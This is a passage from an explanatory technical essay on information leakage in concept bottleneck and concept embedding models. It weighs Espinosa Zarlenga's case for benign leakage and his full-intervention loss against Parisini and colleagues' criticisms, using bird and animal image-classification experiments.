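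Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that CEMs leak but disagrees that leakage should be avoided. When the concept set is incomplete, a model whose representations depend only on the true concept values cannot use the other information in the image. He argues that incomplete concept sets are normal in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Generating concepts automatically does not solve the problem, since models built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

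How much this argument matters depends on what is missing. With lizards and frogs, a leak-free model cannot exceed 50 per cent accuracy. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a label predictor that Parisini and colleagues trained on the true concept values reached 83.6 per cent, higher than a typical uncorrected CEM on the same task. In the bird task, errors in predicting the concepts can therefore reduce accuracy more than the leak-free limit does.

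#### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that leakage is benign when it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation Ĉᵢ splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it does not change. R stands for all the residuals.

The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The residuals must contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. In the reptile task, this is the 1 bit that distinguishes scaly skin from smooth skin.

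The second condition is localization:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". What a concept adds to the prediction of the label must be found in the part that an intervention changes. Suppose two species differ only in wing colour, so that the true wing colour supplies 1 bit once the other concepts are known. If the residuals also encode wing colour, the part that a user can change adds nothing, the left side is 0 and the condition fails. A user could correct the wing colour, but the label predictor could keep using the old value.

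These conditions justify less leakage than CEMs have. Missing concepts justify storing information that the labelled concepts lack, but not storing the value of "black throat" in the vector for "black crown" when "black throat" has its own vector. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position between the two sides on these grounds. It accepts that well-controlled leakage about the label can be useful when concepts are insufficient, but regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable. However, a CEM with a linear label predictor needs leakage between concepts to solve the XOR task. A non-linear predictor would remove that need.

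Sufficiency also does not guarantee that the model uses the information. Mutual information measures what any decoder could extract, but a CEM has only its own label predictor. In the robot benchmark of *Measuring What Matters*, the CEM's embeddings encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, but its label predictor made little use of it. A classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet recognised the shape with 99 per cent accuracy, while one trained only on robots with familiar feet was between 30 and 90 per cent accurate on the unfamiliar ones. A predictor trained on the familiar robots therefore could not reliably extract the information.

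#### The full-intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong labels after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = average of L_task(y, f(g(x | C := c))).

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck for image x with all the true concept values c inserted. In a scalar CBM, using this loss is the same as training the label predictor independently on true values. In a CEM, the bottleneck still contains embeddings computed from the image, so the loss also trains those embeddings to supply information that the concepts lack. Adding the loss to a CEM made training take about 10 per cent longer.

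He proves that minimising this loss leads to sufficiency under certain assumptions. If the label predictor is as good as it can be, the average cross-entropy equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the corrected bottleneck is known. That bottleneck consists of the concepts and the residuals, so

lowest possible L_int = H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. Training can lower the loss further only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. In the reptile task, H(Y | C) is 1 bit, so if the residuals supply 0.6 bits about the skin, the loss cannot fall below 0.4 bits.

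The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction, which may not be true of a linear layer. It also assumes that the true concept values can be recovered from the corrected bottleneck. This second assumption fails in a CEM whose active and inactive embeddings are the same, because the bottleneck is then identical whatever the user answers. The theorem therefore assumes part of what localization is supposed to provide.

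### Why the label predictor might rely on the concepts

The loss does not directly enforce localization. A hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled units could store all the information about the species in those units, ignore the corrected concepts and still have a low loss. Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis for why this doesn't happen is based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions when several would fit the data.

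He makes the same argument for RandInt. If the true value of "white wings" always appears in the same place, reading it there is simpler than having the encoder store it again elsewhere. He expects training to favour the simpler solution, which would produce both localization and a good response to corrections.

For indirect evidence, he trained a network on the incomplete bird task with no concept penalty. He chose 22 units in its second-to-last layer and inserted the true concept values there when computing L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections. The 22 units also learned to predict the matching concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8 per cent, although the training objective did not directly reward this. Models trained to predict the concepts reach about 94 per cent.

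The result fits the hypothesis, but it does not show that simplicity is the cause. True concept values are informative from the first training step, when the encoder's outputs are still close to useless, so the label predictor may give the concepts large weights early and then keep them. Introducing L_int only after the encoder had learned to predict the label could distinguish the two explanations.

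One of his additional tests suggests that the effect may depend on extra measures in training. The test used the SUN dataset, which has 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each. For some models, he randomly switched off 75 per cent of the unlabelled units during training to stop them from memorising images and to push the label predictor towards the named concepts.

### Results with 22 bird concepts

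Most of the experiments used the incomplete CUB task, which keeps 22 concepts. Without the new loss, three kinds of model did not become more accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected more concepts: CEMs trained without RandInt, joint scalar CBMs with logits, and hybrid CBMs with 500 unlabelled units. With the new loss, all three became more accurate with corrections. He found similar improvements for CEMs and hybrids on other image collections.

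With all 112 concepts, these models responded even without the new loss, although CEMs without RandInt improved only slightly. The failure therefore seems to come from leakage combined with missing concepts rather than leakage alone.

The new loss helps some designs more than others. On incomplete AwA2, joint scalar CBMs trained with it started out more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. Corrections erase the extra information in a scalar CBM whatever the training objective.

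#### A leaky hybrid against a leak-free model

Espinosa Zarlenga tested whether leakage makes a model less interpretable by comparing two models with linear label predictors. One was an independently trained scalar CBM, which he treats as leak-free. The other was a hybrid with 500 unlabelled units in addition to its 22 concepts. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists.

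| | Label accuracy (%) | Concept AUC (%) | Top five weights shared with the scalar CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scalar CBM | 47.61 | 93.90 | 4.45 (a second scalar CBM with a different random start) |
| Hybrid with L_int | 73.31 | 93.65 | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without L_int | – | – | 2.01 |

The hybrid is much more accurate than the scalar CBM, predicts the concepts about equally well, and gives its largest weights to nearly the same concepts. The overlap between the two models' most heavily weighted concepts is not significantly different from the overlap between two scalar CBMs. He asks why anyone should call the scalar model interpretable but not the hybrid.

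The 26-point difference in accuracy is more than a leak-free model would lose from the missing concepts alone. As noted above, the true values of these 22 concepts are enough for 83.6 per cent accuracy. Independent training also reduces accuracy, because the label predictor learns from true concept values but then receives imperfect predictions. In the 2023 experiments on CUB, an independent scalar CBM reached only 60.3 per cent even with all 112 concepts.

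The results after correction are better evidence that the hybrid uses extra information. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the scalar CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. A model that received only those 22 values could not be expected to do this, so the unlabelled units must supply useful information.

#### What the largest weights leave out

The overlap in weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because many small weights can together affect the score more than a few large ones. In a linear label predictor, each unit contributes its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose a species has five concepts with weights of 2 and values of 1, and 500 unlabelled units with weights of 0.1 and values of 1. The concepts have the five largest weights, but they contribute 10 to the score while the unlabelled units contribute 50.

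The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, but the values of the unlabelled units are unbounded. Multiplying those values by 100 and dividing their weights by 100 would leave every prediction unchanged, but could remove the unlabelled units from the list.

The test shows that the hybrid ranks the concepts much as the scalar CBM does, but not how much of the hybrid's decision depends on them. A more direct test would keep the 22 concept values fixed, replace the 500 unlabelled values with those from another photograph, and count how often the predicted species changed.

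The comparison also does not carry over directly to CEMs. A CEM's effective weight for a concept, w·(c⁺ − c⁻), varies from image to image, so a species has no single ranking of concepts. Two birds of the same species could have the same concept probabilities but different lists of most important concepts.

#### ProbCBM does not fit the argument

Espinosa Zarlenga cites ProbCBM, CEM and MixCEM as evidence that leaky models can respond well to corrections. He says an intervention in these models preserves the leaked information because it swaps one image-dependent vector for another. This is true of CEMs, but ProbCBM inserts an anchor that is the same for every image. *Measuring What Matters* also notes that this loses the information from the image.

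After full correction, ProbCBM has no residual, so it cannot satisfy the sufficiency condition when concepts are missing. It still responds well to corrections on the incomplete bird task, which shows that a model can use image-based vectors before a correction and benefit when the correction removes them. This result does not show that leakage that survives a correction is harmless.

### Correcting a model and understanding it

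Espinosa Zarlenga argues that claims about lost interpretability are often impossible to test because the people who make them do not define interpretability. He therefore uses the field's common measures, which are concept accuracy, response to corrections and the weights of the label predictor. By these measures, a well-trained leaky model can do as well as a leak-free one or better.

This is a fair objection to some of the literature, but Parisini and colleagues give a testable definition. If two images have the same concept values but get different labels, the named concepts alone do not determine the output. A CEM can fail this test and still respond perfectly to corrections. An intervention curve shows that changing a concept changes the label in a useful way, but not what determined the label before the change or what else contributes to it afterwards.

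He also replies that missing concepts limit every model, because even a leak-free one cannot fully explain its predictions when the concept set is incomplete. This confuses explaining the prediction with explaining the correct answer. A leak-free scalar CBM gives lizards and frogs the same label because both have four legs and lay eggs, and those two values fully explain its prediction. The prediction is wrong for half the animals, but the user can see how the model reached it and may notice that a concept is missing. A CEM is more likely to be right, but the user cannot tell from its list of concepts that it relied on the animal's skin.

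He also argues on practical grounds that a partial explanation is still useful, that human experts explain their decisions only in part, and that the leak-free alternative is less accurate and offers no more insight into the missing information. These are good reasons to prefer a CEM when the user's main task is to supply facts and get a better label. They are less persuasive when the user has to decide whether to trust a recommendation or justify it to someone else, as in the cancer example.

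The two sides disagree about what to do when a task's concepts are insufficient to predict its labels. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training several label predictors on the true concept values. If none is accurate enough and no more concept labels are available, they would consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this advice impractical because it would rule out most real tasks.

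In his ICML slides, he questions the claims that leakage harms interventions and interpretability, but not the claim that it makes models less safe. The paper accepts that leakage can severely weaken interventions on unfamiliar inputs (leakage poisoning). It also accepts that label predictors can exploit misleading patterns, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks. In a CEM, however, such a pattern can remain in the embedding after a user has corrected the concept, and the list of probabilities would not reveal it.
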